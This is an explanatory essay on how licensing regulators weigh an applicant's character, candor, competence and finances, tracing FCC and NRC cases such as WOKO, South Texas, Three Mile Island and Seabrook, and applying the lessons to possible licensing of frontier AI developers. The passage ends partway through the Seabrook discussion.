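# Character, competence and honesty as conditions of a license, from nuclear plants to frontier AI

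## What a license asks about the applicant

A license is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as running a nuclear reactor or selling a medicine. Licensing agencies spend most of their effort on the activity or product itself, such as whether the reactor will stay cool or the drug will work. Some licensing laws also require the agency to judge the applicant, whether a person or a company. Officials then look at whether the applicant has told the truth and followed the rules in the past, whether its staff know their work, and whether it can pay to do the work properly. In the United States, nuclear and broadcasting regulators have made such judgments for decades, and regulators of medicines and casinos face similar ones.

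AI has recently raised the same problem. Companies need no license to build the most capable AI systems in the United States, but the companies that build them have made public promises about safety and various commitments to governments, so they have a record. If a government one day required permission to train or release such systems, it would have to decide whether that record counts as evidence.

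### Approving a design and approving an operator

A finding that a design is safe holds for any owner, and it stays true as long as nobody alters the design. Approving an operator is closer to a prediction, because the agency has to judge what people will do over the next several decades, mostly when no inspector is watching. Road law also treats the two separately, with one official approving the car and another approving the driver, and good brakes are no evidence that the driver will stop at a red light.

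In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress required judgments about both the applicant and the plant for nuclear power. Under the section titled *License applications* in the U.S. Code, an applicant must supply whatever the Commission needs to judge its technical and financial qualifications, character, citizenship and any other qualification the Commission thinks appropriate. (The Commission was then the Atomic Energy Commission; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later took over its licensing work.) A separate sentence requires the applicant to state the amount, kind and source of the nuclear material, the place of use and the specific characteristics of the facility, so that the Commission can find that the plant will give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Those specifications become part of the license.

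Another section of the Act bars anyone from transferring a nuclear license, directly or by selling control of the company that holds it, unless the Commission has first obtained full information and consented in writing. A sale does not change the plant's design, so this requirement shows that the license also depends on who holds it.

Twenty years earlier Congress had written almost the same list for radio. The Communications Act of 1934, in the U.S. Code section *Requirements for license*, requires applicants to provide facts about the "citizenship, character, and financial, technical, and other qualifications of the applicant". It then lists the station's location, frequencies, power and hours as separate items. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) grants the license if it finds that doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity".

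Both Acts also let the agency demand further written statements after the application is filed and while the license is in force. Applicants for reactor licenses must make their statements under oath or affirmation, a requirement Congress dropped for broadcasters in 1962. The U.S. Code's *Revocation of licenses* lets the nuclear commission revoke a license for any material false statement in the application, meaning one that could affect the commission's decision.

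Neither section defines character or specifies how to weigh a doubtful applicant against a sound plant. Congress left those questions to the agencies and the courts, and the nuclear commission did not have to face them directly until after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### What the words mean

In ordinary speech, "character" covers nearly everything about a person. A federal judge used the word that way in *Mester v. United States* (1947), listing qualities from integrity and temperament to sportsmanship and altruism. In *Character and Candor Requirements for FCC Licensees*, written in the late 1950s, the Yale law professor Ralph S. Brown called character an "amorphous trait" and noted that the FCC had never tried to define it comprehensively.

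In *Mester*, the people who wanted to buy a radio station also ran an edible oil business. Authorities had condemned its products several times under the food laws, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered it to stop false advertising, and it had settled a case over wartime price ceilings. The buyers then misdescribed this record to the FCC. The court held that the FCC could count these matters against them, and that character includes "a person's disposition to be ingenuous and truthful".

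That narrower sense is the useful one for licensing. Character here means a licensee's disposition to tell the truth and obey the rules, as inferred from its conduct. The reference to conduct matters because the FCC's early history includes some bad attempts to infer character from other things. Brown recounts that in 1955 the agency proposed rules that would have barred Communist Party members from holding amateur and commercial operators' licenses. Rival applicants also combed through each other's pasts. In a contest over a Denver television license, the complaint against one side was that it had promoted "Bank Night", a cash drawing for moviegoers that had been a craze in the 1930s.

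Lawbreaking is a firmer basis for judging an applicant, though also an imperfect one. The FCC said in 1951 that it would consider how willful, recent and frequent an applicant's violations were, and that it would not set a blanket policy. J. S. Love, Jr., who owned a hotel in Biloxi, Mississippi, and openly ignored the state's prohibition law, still got a radio license in 1947. When he applied for a television license a decade later, a hearing examiner decided that such persistent violations must have eroded his character. The commissioners disagreed and found that the case raised no question of character, though Love lost the license on other grounds. Mississippi was taxing the illegal liquor sales at ten percent. Love's liquor sales were weak evidence about how he would run a station or whether he would lie to the FCC. The case lacked what lawyers call a nexus, a connection between the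 past misconduct and the activity to be licensed.

Four other terms sit close to character, and writers often blur them.

Competence is the ability of an organization and its managers to run the licensed activity safely. The closest statutory phrase is "technical qualifications", but competence is broader, since a company can employ excellent engineers and still manage them badly.

Integrity concerns whether managers act on what they know and say, even when doing so costs them money. Nuclear rulings use the word alongside "character". A manager who truthfully tells the agency that a valve is unsafe, then keeps running the plant with it, has been honest but has not acted with integrity.

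Candor means telling the regulator all the relevant facts, and doing so unprompted where there is a duty to speak. An applicant can fail at it without uttering a false sentence, which separates it from misrepresentation, a false statement made with intent to deceive. (The courts worked out the tests for both mainly in broadcasting cases.)

Financial qualification is proof that the applicant can pay to build, run and close the activity safely. An honest and competent company can still fail this requirement.

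Two imaginary reactor operators show why an agency should judge honesty and competence separately. One company's crews misread gauges and botch maintenance, and its managers report every mistake to the regulator the same day. The other company's plant runs smoothly, but when a backup pump fails a test, the managers repeat the test until the pump passes and report only the pass. The second plant is usually safer. The regulator knows about the first plant's problems, though, and can order training, new managers or a shutdown. It knows only what the second company's managers choose to report, so it won't learn that the pump is unreliable until the plant needs it.

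### What a regulator can do with a record

The bluntest way for an agency to use a bad record is to refuse the license. The FCC did this to the radio station WOKO, whose general manager had repeatedly concealed that a vice president of the CBS network was the real owner of 24 percent of its stock. The agency would not hear evidence about how well the station had performed, or approve a reorganization to protect the other shareholders, although the majority shareholders had not known of the concealment. An appeals court thought the FCC's decision arbitrary, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1946, on the ground that "the fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed". The justices accepted that it was a hard case, and it shows that refusing a license can harm innocent owners and the public that used the service, as well as the person who lied.

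An applicant's record can also change how far the regulator believes the applicant's own evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator puts the chance that a product is safe at 80 percent before seeing any tests. The applicant runs a test that passes 95 percent of safe products and, by mistake, 10 percent of unsafe ones. If the applicant reports honestly, a reported pass raises the regulator's confidence to about 97 percent. If the regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the applicant would report a failure as a pass, the same report raises confidence only to about 88 percent. The chance that the product is unsafe is then nearly five times what it was with the honest applicant. If the applicant is certain to report a pass whatever the result, the regulator's confidence stays at 80 percent.

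The product is the same in all three cases. If the regulator ran the test itself, the applicant's honesty would not affect the assessment. Honesty therefore matters most when the regulator depends on tests that the applicant both runs and reports. In that situation, a history of deception makes every part of the application less credible, including the parts that are true.

Incompetence, like dishonesty, weakens an applicant's evidence, but it usually does less harm. A sloppy laboratory makes mistakes both for and against approval, and a regulator can often catch them by asking for the test again. A dishonest laboratory skews its results toward approval, and repeating the test is less likely to expose this because the same people run it.

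Finally, an agency can use its doubts about an applicant as a reason to attach conditions to the license. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Commission write terms into each license, so it can grant one and require more inspection, an outside auditor or a change of managers. Before the agency imposes conditions, applicants often offer remediation, meaning changes of people, structure or practice that are supposed to show that the misconduct will not recur. Soon after the WOKO decision, the FCC renewed another station's license despite a misstatement about its ownership, because the owners had blamed a lawyer's bad advice and dismissed the lawyer. Conditions work well for an honest but inept operator. They do much less about a deceitful one if they only produce more reports from the same managers, so inspectors then have to see things at first hand.

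### Frontier AI developers

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable in existence, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since September 2023 many of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies that tie safeguards to model capabilities. A framework is one kind of safety commitment, a public promise by a developer about testing, safeguards, disclosure or pausing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. In its framework, OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a model at the "High" level, meaning one that could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. For models at the "Critical" level, which open up new kinds of severe harm, it requires safeguards during development.

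*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published safety policy in December 2025. All twelve policies included some oversight of how the company carries out the policy. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven companies said they intended to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, so that the results would not understate what it can do. These counts cover only what the companies wrote down, and all twelve policies allowed for later revision.

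The developer mostly runs the tests that its framework calls for and decides what the results mean. An applicant's honesty matters most in that situation, yet proposals for AI licensing have tended to concentrate on the model. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at RAND, described how an agency might license each stage of the work, from the computing cluster to training to release. His conditions were secure facilities, testing during and after training, and monitoring once the model is in use. They did not include the developer's past conduct. But he also observed that machine learning expertise was mostly in industry and academia, that the federal government lacked it, and that the science of evaluating AI was in its infancy. An agency in that position would have to rely heavily on what developers told it.

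Models and tests have both improved a lot since Smith wrote in January 2024, but the dependence on the developer's word may not have eased. In December 2026 Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Her institute campaigns for compulsory audits, so she has a position to defend, but audits are also the obvious way to reduce that dependence.

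As of early December 2026, no US statute requires a developer to obtain a license before training or releasing a frontier model. AP reported that several bills were in circulation, with no consensus on what a final law would contain. One of them, which would make government authorization compulsory for advanced models, was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The accord that the heads of the leading companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, as is the arrangement in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which the White House issued in June. The order invites developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities to give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it expressly disclaims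 any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. An analysis in Just Security that month pointed out that the president would have needed authority from an existing or new statute to go further.

Several states have gone further than Congress, but the duties that *United States*, a November 2026 survey by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, highlights do not require developers to ask permission. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California's law also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so breaking a promise made in one can be a breach of the law, even though no license depends on it.

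The federal government has nonetheless found ways to stop a release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework drawn up under the executive order is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly settled the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed open questions about it, including which models it covers. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer's past conduct plays any part in the government's decisions.

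## How Three Mile Island and South Texas tested the honesty of nuclear managers

Two cases in the 1980s made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) work out what should count against an applicant's character. At the South Texas Project, which consisted of two unfinished reactors, quality inspectors faced threats for doing their jobs. At Three Mile Island, the owners wanted to restart an undamaged reactor after employees had falsified safety tests at the damaged one beside it.

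In those years a three-member licensing board, normally a lawyer and two technical specialists, heard the evidence on a disputed license. An appeal board reviewed its decisions, and the NRC's five commissioners had the last word. The parties were the company, the NRC's own staff, and the intervenors, who were states, citizens' groups and neighbors that had won the right to take part. The commissioners said that bad character could cost a company its license, but Hansell warned in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*, a 1982 guide for intervenors, that the agency had never refused a utility a license for a nuclear plant. He thought the NRC behaved more like the industry's partner than a neutral regulator.

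### Inspectors under threat at South Texas

Houston Lighting and Power was building the two South Texas reactors, near Bay City, for itself, another utility and the cities of San Antonio and Austin. In 1973 it had hired Brown & Root, a construction firm, to design the plant, build it and run the quality program, so the firm was responsible for checking its own work. Quality inspectors look for defects such as gaps in concrete or cracks in welds, and they sign the records that the NRC later relies on.

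The NRC's staff issued the results of a special investigation of that program in the spring of 1980. The investigators confirmed that people on the site had harassed, intimidated and threatened inspectors, and that managers had failed to support the inspectors. They also found poor practices in pouring concrete, which may have left voids in structural walls, and raised doubts about the welding and about how firmly crews had packed the soil around safety-related structures. Two citizens' groups that opposed the plant also alleged that inspectors had been assaulted, and that some had played cards for four months rather than risk going out on the site to do their inspections.

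Threats of this kind make a company's evidence unreliable even if its managers never lie. An inspector who is afraid to report a bad weld leaves a clean record. The managers may pass that record to the regulator in good faith, and the regulator cannot tell it from the record of a good weld.

On April 30, 1980, the NRC's enforcement staff proposed a penalty of $100,000 and listed 28 violations, illustrated by about 50 incidents. They also ordered Houston to show why safety-related construction should not stop after 90 days and stay stopped until the company had completed ten tasks. Their central criticism was that Houston knew too little about the work to control Brown & Root. They also flagged two apparent false statements, about testing and observation work, in the safety analysis Houston had submitted for its license. By then, the NRC had investigated the project 12 times in two and a half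 years and had sent five letters calling for immediate action.

Houston paid the penalty and accepted most of the violations. It said it could not admit or deny specific incidents of harassment without names, places and dates, but conceded that such incidents "probably did occur". It traced its troubles to six root causes, including unclear procedures, weak audits and senior managers who were not visible enough in quality work. In a footnote, the commissioners wondered whether these causes were symptoms of something more basic.

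### Ignorance as a ground for refusing a license

The citizens' groups asked for a hearing on the enforcement order, where they hoped to argue that the NRC should revoke the construction permit. The commissioners refused in September 1980 because the groups' complaint was that the order was too mild, and under earlier rulings nobody had a right to a hearing on that. More important for the groups, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) used the same ruling, CLI-80-32, to tell the licensing board handling the operating license to decide early, and separately from everything else, whether Houston's conduct should lead it to refuse the license.

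In that decision, the commissioners focused on whether Houston had handed too much responsibility for construction to Brown & Root and whether it had failed to keep itself informed about the work. They wrote that "abdication of responsibility or abdication of knowledge" could by itself justify denying or revoking a license. They reasoned that licensing decisions are largely predictions, so a utility that had not watched its builder might not watch its reactor operators either.

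Under CLI-80-32, a licensee's ignorance of a problem also counts against it, at least when it should have known. If only lies counted, managers could protect their record by keeping bad news from reaching them and then truthfully telling the regulator that they knew of no problem. The commissioners said such ignorance could be a failure of either competence or character, and did not settle which. That seems right, since some managers are unable to keep track of a large project and others prefer not to.

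In a footnote, the commissioners discussed false statements, which they thought were perhaps of more concern. The Act let the agency revoke a license for a material false statement. The commissioners had no doubt that they could also refuse a new or renewed license on that ground, certainly if the falsehood was deliberate, and perhaps even if the applicant had merely disregarded whether the statement was true. For deliberate falsehoods, they relied on the Supreme Court's decision in the WOKO radio case.

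The abdication rule also came from broadcasting. Two commissioners, Gilinsky and Bradford, pointed out that federal courts had already upheld FCC decisions against stations whose owners had given up control of their operations or lost touch with them. They added that the Atomic Energy Act's licensing provisions were modeled partly on the radio statute. Commissioner Hendrie supported the main ruling but not these additional views, and Chairman Ahearne agreed only with the result because he thought the opinion contained many extraneous comments.

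The citizens' groups also worried that by the time a board ruled on the operating license, Houston would have spent millions more dollars, making it harder to refuse. The commissioners responded by quoting a federal appeals court, which had held that the utility, not the public, must bear the risk that safety questions prove intractable. The legal rule is clear, but it doesn't show that a board would turn down a nearly finished plant. By Hansell's count, the NRC had still never refused one as of 1982.

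### The Quadrex report and the change of contractor

In December 1980, the licensing board turned the commissioners' instructions into a list of issues. It asked whether Houston's record, leaving aside any later improvements, was bad enough to show that the company lacked the competence or character for a license. It then asked separately whether the company had since done enough to fix the problems. If the board had asked only the second question, a thorough cleanup could have hidden how serious the original conduct was.

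Hearings began on May 12, 1981. On September 24, with the hearings still under way, Houston told the board that it had dismissed Brown & Root as the plant's designer. Bechtel would take over the design, and Ebasco Services later replaced Brown & Root as the builder. On September 28 Houston told the board about a review of Brown & Root's engineering, dating from May, by an outside firm, Quadrex Corporation. The board had spent about four months taking evidence on Houston's honesty and its supervision of Brown & Root without a report that bore directly on that supervision.

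The outside review of the contractor's engineering both helped and hurt Houston. Commissioning it was what one would expect from an owner that was finally paying attention, which helped on the question of whether Houston had abdicated its responsibilities. But Houston kept the review from the board until after the contractor had gone, which raised doubts about whether it would volunteer bad news. In December 1981 the board met the parties to work out how the new facts affected the case, and it split the hearing into three phases.

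Houston's changes to its own organization mattered more than its dismissal of Brown & Root, the contractor that had built the plant badly. Houston was the license applicant, and the complaint against it was that it had failed to supervise its contractor. It could fail to supervise Bechtel too. Houston put an executive vice president in charge of the project almost full time and had the head of quality assurance report directly to him. It also hired more quality specialists, retrained key staff and improved its audits.

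The licensing board eventually found the company acceptable. The NRC's staff had made the case for this in a draft decision that it asked the board to adopt. In that draft, *NRC Staff's Proposed Opinion, Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order*, Gutierrez (1982) stressed that Houston had confirmed nearly all the violations, paid the penalty and adequately carried out the tasks the NRC had set. He discussed character and competence under separate headings. The staff had discovered the violations and was now vouching for the company that committed them. This change of mind was reasonable if the improvements were real, but it left a citizens' group with far fewer resources as the main opponent of the license.

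Houston got its license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Issuance of Facility Operating License* for Unit 2 lists the company first among the licensees. The threat of refusal had led the company to change its contractor, managers and procedures while the question was open. But when the case ended, the NRC had announced the abdication rule without having used it to turn a utility away.

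### Three Mile Island's other reactor

Metropolitan Edison shut down Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, for refueling in February 1979. On March 28 an accident severely damaged Unit 2. In July the NRC ordered the company to keep Unit 1 shut, and in August it set up a hearing to determine whether the reactor could run safely. The accident had not damaged Unit 1, so much of the dispute was about the people who would operate it. The commissioners asked the licensing board to examine the company's staffing, structure and training, whether its managers' conduct during the accident had revealed failings, and how the plant's past violations compared with the industry's.

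The commissioners had expected the hearings to take 60 days. They took 155, and the record grew to more than 100,000 pages. In August 1981 the licensing board decided in the company's favor on management, with some conditions, but left two matters open: a report that operators had cheated on their examinations, and a criminal investigation into whether operators at Unit 2 had falsified leak tests before the accident.

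### Falsified leak tests

Operators at Unit 2 had to test the reactor's cooling system for leaks every 72 hours and take the reactor out of service if the leakage was above one gallon per minute. Harold Hartman, a control room operator, told the NRC's staff in May 1979 that for several months before the accident it had been hard to get a result below the limit. The operators kept the reactor running anyway. According to Hartman, they repeated the test until they got a passing result, sometimes by secretly adding water or hydrogen to the system, and threw the failing results away. He said their supervisors knew.

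Neither the NRC nor the company began to investigate these charges until March 1980, when Hartman repeated them on television. The NRC's staff stopped a month later because the Justice Department had taken over. In February 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to criminal falsification of leak-rate data. The federal prosecutor told the court what he would have proved at a trial. When an operator showed three supervisors a result with too much leakage, they told him, with an obscenity, that they didn't want to see it. An NRC inspector had discovered the practice in October 1978, five months before the accident. The company did not stop it, failed to file required reports, and sent the NRC memoranda about proper procedures that it falsely claimed to have given its operators.

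The last detail reflects worst on the company's character. According to the prosecutor, supervisors knew about the falsified tests, and when the regulator caught them, the company deceived the regulator about the remedy. This is worse than operators falsifying tests without approval from above because they were under pressure to keep a plant running.

The NRC also reviewed the tests at Unit 1 for the year before the accident and found that operators had improperly conducted 38 out of 645. The commissioners thought this much less serious because only three of the 38 would have shown excessive leakage if done properly, so the operators had little reason to cheat. The Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the intervenors, objected that having little need to falsify tests would not excuse doing so. A federal appeals court later agreed with this logic but accepted the lack of motive as some evidence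 against a pattern of fraud.

### Cheating on examinations

Shortly before the licensing board's first decision, the NRC's staff reported that it was investigating two senior reactor operators for cheating on the agency's license examinations. The board reopened the hearing and appointed a special master, a kind of deputy judge, to take evidence. He had the operators testify without hearing one another's accounts. In July 1982, after receiving his report, the board again found in favor of restart but added conditions, four of them on the training program.

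The appeal board was not convinced that this went far enough. In May 1984, in ALAB-772, it called for more evidence on what the cheating implied about the quality of the training. The regulator uses examination results as evidence of competence, and a training program that produces people who need to cheat may not be teaching them much. The licensing board held the extra hearings and in May 1985 found the program adequate, on the condition that the company also set up a way to check how its trainees performed on the job.

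The chairman of the licensing board, Ivan Smith, wrote to a federal judge who was about to sentence a Unit 2 operator for cheating. He asked her to be lenient and told her that future deception was very unlikely. One citizens' group argued that he had made up his mind and should be disqualified. The appeals court found that he had shown poor judgment in writing the letter, but not bias.

### The mailgram and the reply to the NRC

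Two other issues involved more senior executives. Herman Dieckamp was president of General Public Utilities (GPU), Metropolitan Edison's parent company. On May 9, 1979, six weeks after the accident, he sent Congressman Morris Udall a mailgram about it (a telegram delivered with the ordinary mail). In ALAB-772, the appeal board ordered a hearing on whether the message was truthful.

The other issue arose from a fine that the NRC proposed in October 1979 for procedural violations connected with the accident. In its reply, the company denied that its failure to follow certain procedures for a relief valve had delayed recognition of the accident. Its own task force, led by the engineer Robert Keaten, had reached a different view in a draft report. Senior managers read and revised drafts of that report while the company was preparing its reply, and intervenors alleged that someone had changed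 the report to match the reply. The NRC's staff concluded that some statements in the reply were "neither accurate nor complete" and contradicted information the company had.

The staff blamed two officers, E. Wallace and Robert Arnold, for the inaccuracies in the reply. They also blamed Dieckamp, who had reviewed it, thought one of its arguments "kind of thin", and let it stand. The commissioners called his decision "unwise" but did not think it raised a significant safety concern. It is hard to say how much weight the decision deserved. Executives often let weak arguments through in legal correspondence, but a reply to a safety regulator about the causes of a major accident calls for more care.

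Much of what the NRC learned about this company came from outside its own hearings. The leak tests became an issue because an operator talked and a prosecutor investigated. The evidence about the reply surfaced in GPU's lawsuit against Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, for damages from the accident. The licensing board's 155 days of hearings were useful for examining training and organization but less effective at discovering what managers had hidden.

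### Who knew, who had left and what had changed

By 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appeal board wanted the record reopened on four matters. It was deciding whether management could run the plant "in a competent, responsible, and safe manner", and it did not think it had enough evidence to answer. ALAB-738 covered the leak tests at Unit 2, and a later decision, ALAB-772, added the training, the mailgram and the leak tests at Unit 1.

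The commissioners disagreed, ruling in February 1985 that the licensing board should finish its decisions on the training and the mailgram, on which it had already taken evidence, and that the restart case needed no other hearings. They used the ordinary test for reopening a closed record, which is whether the new evidence is timely, matters to safety, and might have changed the outcome.

To decide whether the evidence of falsified tests mattered to safety, the commissioners first asked whether the people likely to have been responsible now held responsible management jobs at the new operating company or took a direct part in running Unit 1. If so, the company had changed in name only and the doubts about its integrity remained. If not, the commissioners still had to ask whether the new people, structure and procedures gave reasonable assurance that similar violations would not recur.

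GPU had made many changes to pass this test. In 1982 it replaced Metropolitan Edison as operator with a new subsidiary, GPU Nuclear. It later added three outside directors, who formed a safety committee with its own staff and budget. Arnold resigned as the subsidiary's president, and Dieckamp stepped down as its chairman and chief executive but remained president of the parent. Eight of the subsidiary's twelve senior officers had joined the GPU companies after the accident, and only one of the other four had a connection with Metropolitan Edison. GPU Nuclear planned to employ 915 people at Unit 1, up from 315, and had 55 people working on training, compared with seven at Metropolitan Edison. Of 435 key staff, 235 had joined after the accident and another 100 had never worked with Metropolitan Edison, which leaves about 100 who had.

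Three people still linked the old company to the new one. Michael Ross, the manager of operations at Unit 1, had also held a license for Unit 2. The NRC's investigators found that he had spent only the minimum time at Unit 2 needed to keep that license and had taken no part in the falsification. The other two were Dieckamp and William Kuhns, GPU's chairman. The commissioners thought it highly unlikely that such senior executives would have known the details of routine leak testing. They also relied on the prosecutor's statement to the court that his evidence did not indicate that either man took part in the falsification or knew of it.

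This reasoning is in tension with the abdication rule from the South Texas ruling, where the commissioners had said that a licensee's failure to know what was happening at its plant could be disqualifying. At Three Mile Island, the executives' lack of knowledge counted in their favor. The two can be reconciled, since the South Texas rule was about the company, and a company can abdicate responsibility without each of its executives being at fault. The commissioners also found that Kuhns and Dieckamp had not been responsible for the attitude at Unit 2 that allowed the falsification. Still, a regulator that clears senior managers because they were too senior to know should explain who should have told them and why nobody did.

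The February ruling also required GPU to get the commissioners' specific approval before giving a responsible management or operating job at Unit 1 to anyone who had operated Unit 2 before the accident, or to anyone in several named categories of Unit 2 managers. Ross was exempt. The ruling required GPU to keep its enlarged board and the safety committee. The commissioners opened a separate proceeding on the individuals who might have falsified tests, some of whom had moved to other nuclear plants.

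A rule about who may hold which job is easy to enforce because an inspector can check a list of names, so it is a better condition to put on a dishonest licensee than a promise to be truthful. But it cannot prevent new people from picking up old habits, which is why the second half of the commissioners' test, on structure and procedures, was necessary.

### The restart and the dissent

On May 29, 1985, the commissioners voted to let Unit 1 run again. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the vote was 4 to 1 and that Pennsylvania's governor and both its senators had asked for a delay until the NRC held further hearings on the company's competence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), known as CLI-85-9, gives a legal reason for not waiting. The commissioners had shut the plant by an order that took effect before any hearing, which the law treats as a drastic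 step. The law required them to lift such an order once they had adequately resolved the concerns behind it.

By then the NRC's staff had certified that the company had met all 155 conditions set during the proceedings. The commissioners allowed the restart before the licensing board had ruled on whether the mailgram from Dieckamp, the parent company's president, was truthful. They said the issue did not justify keeping the plant shut and that they could impose further measures later if the board found them necessary. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), opponents appealed immediately.

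A federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the NRC's restart decision by two votes to one. Judge Stapleton (1985), in *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc*, stressed that the court could only review whether the NRC had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. As he saw it, the NRC could investigate the old misconduct in the leak tests within the restart case, adding to a delay of five and a half years, or investigate it separately. He wrote that at some point "proceedings must terminate in outcomes". More delay would have been justified if the misconduct still affected the safety of Unit 1, but the commissioners had found, for reasons they explained, that it did not.

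Judge Adams dissented from Stapleton's opinion mainly because nobody had examined the leak tests at a public hearing. Everyone had known about Hartman's charges during the 1981 hearings, he wrote, but the NRC's staff had discouraged the parties from pursuing them while the criminal investigation continued. The licensing board had then made its favorable finding on management subject to that investigation. In his view, the commissioners had cancelled an inquiry that had only been postponed. He argued that the restart, with its 155 new conditions, changed the terms of the license, and that the Act therefore entitled the petitioners to a hearing on every important issue. The majority answered that the order lifted a suspension and did not amend the license.

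Adams also attacked the evidence that cleared the people who remained. The prosecutor had said only that his evidence did not indicate that certain executives were involved, which is weaker than saying they were not. The grand jury's evidence was secret, and the prosecutor's statement came from a plea hearing, where it might have been part of the bargain. Several operators had told investigators that Ross was a stickler for detail and must have known. He attended monthly meetings of Unit 2's supervisors, and the commissioners had presumed that all the other operators and supervisors at Unit 2 knew. The majority replied that they could infer from this that Ross knew too, but did not have to.

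Adams has the stronger argument on one point, even if the majority was right about the law. The commissioners' test depended on who knew, and they answered that mostly from interviews that the intervenors could not conduct and a statement whose basis nobody outside the grand jury could see. Ross had testified at length in 1981, but not about the leak tests at Unit 2. Cross-examination might well have turned up nothing. The hearings had also taken far longer than anyone planned, and the ban on former Unit 2 staff made the answer matter less, except for the three men it did not remove.

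### A direct link to the permission sought

At South Texas and Three Mile Island, the NRC was deciding whether a company should run a reactor at all, so nearly everything in the company's record was relevant. Much of the agency's later work has involved narrower requests to amend one part of a license, extend its term or transfer it to another owner. If every such request put the company's whole history under review, opponents could use a minor technical change to reargue old scandals.

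On December 5, 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2001) ruled on a dispute over license amendments at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. Lawyers cite the ruling, CLI-01-24, for the nuclear version of the nexus requirement, under which a challenge to a licensee's character must show a direct link between the past conduct and the action the licensee is requesting. The commissioners had reasoned similarly at Three Mile Island, when they asked whether the people behind the falsified tests would help run Unit 1.

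As a hypothetical example of the requirement, suppose that a utility's managers once falsified its guards' training records, and the utility now wants to use a new type of reactor fuel. If the same managers oversaw the safety calculations for the fuel, the link between the misconduct and the request is fairly direct, because the NRC would be relying on people who have deceived it before. If other engineers did the calculations and outside experts checked them, the old misconduct has little bearing on the request.

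The requirement is fair to companies, which should not have to answer for the same offense every time they file an application. Its weakness is that dishonesty is not confined to one subject. If the agency considers each request alone, each may look unrelated to the misconduct, and the agency then never weighs the record as a whole. The commissioners had noticed this problem in 1980. They described the South Texas intervenors as trying to look at the whole forest instead of individual trees, and gave them a hearing to do so.

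Instead of ruling on anyone's character, the NRC can punish misleading information directly. Its regulation 10 CFR 50.9 requires applicants and licensees to give the agency information that is complete and accurate in all material respects. They must also notify the agency when they identify information with significant implications for public health and safety. Because the information must be complete, a company can break the rule by leaving things out as well as by making false statements. It can also break the rule through carelessness, so the NRC can act without proving an intent to deceive. Intent still matters when the agency judges what the violation implies about the licensee's future conduct.

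Intervenors who want to argue about character must also meet the rules for admitting a claim to a hearing. A licensing board restated these rules in a January 2025 decision on the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) published in its collected rulings. A claim must state a specific issue that is within the scope of the case and material to the findings the agency has to make. It must also briefly explain its basis, set out the supporting facts or expert opinion at the start, and show a genuine dispute with the company. A board can reject a claim for failing any one of these requirements, and it may not fill in what is missing. The Oconee board rejected all three claims before it, which concerned environmental and accident risks rather than character.

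The same requirements apply to Palisades, a Michigan plant owned by the nuclear company Holtec. In the first half of 2025, a licensing board issued two rulings on amendments to the plant's license, and the commissioners issued two in cases about license transfers. Anyone raising Holtec's honesty in those cases would have had to supply supporting facts in advance and, under the Millstone principle, tie them to the particular amendment or transfer.

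That standard is hard to meet for claims about concealment. In 1980 the commissioners observed that the South Texas groups wanted a hearing because they lacked the evidence and hoped to develop it there. A group in that position today would probably be denied a hearing. It would first need to get the facts from an insider like Hartman, a prosecutor or somebody else's lawsuit.

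## Whether Seabrook's owner could pay for safety

Outsiders can examine a company's finances more easily than its honesty, because they can read its published accounts. In the late 1980s, opponents of Seabrook, a nuclear plant near the New Hampshire coast, used such accounts to argue that its main owner could not afford to run it safely. Although the owner was bankrupt, they lost because the NRC had by then stopped reviewing the finances of electric utilities that applied to operate reactors, and the commissioners refused to make an exception.

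### What a financial check is for

A licensee that is short of money may put off maintenance, or hurry a reactor back into service because an idle reactor earns nothing. The licensee may also be unable to pay for decommissioning, which means shutting the reactor down for good and making the site safe.

Under 10 CFR 50.33(f), the NRC requires an applicant to show that it has the money it needs or has "reasonable assurance" of obtaining it. For a construction permit, the money must cover the estimated cost of building the plant and the related fuel costs. For an operating license, it must cover running the plant for the license period and then closing it. The applicant files estimates of its operating costs for each of the first five years and of the cost of closure, and it names the sources of the money. A company newly formed to own a plant must also describe its financial ties to its shareholders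 and show that the shareholders can pay what they have promised it.

In 1978, when the commissioners ruled on Seabrook's construction permit, they called "reasonable assurance" a more flexible standard than many of their safety criteria. They said it did not normally require a refined analysis of whether an applicant could meet specific costs.

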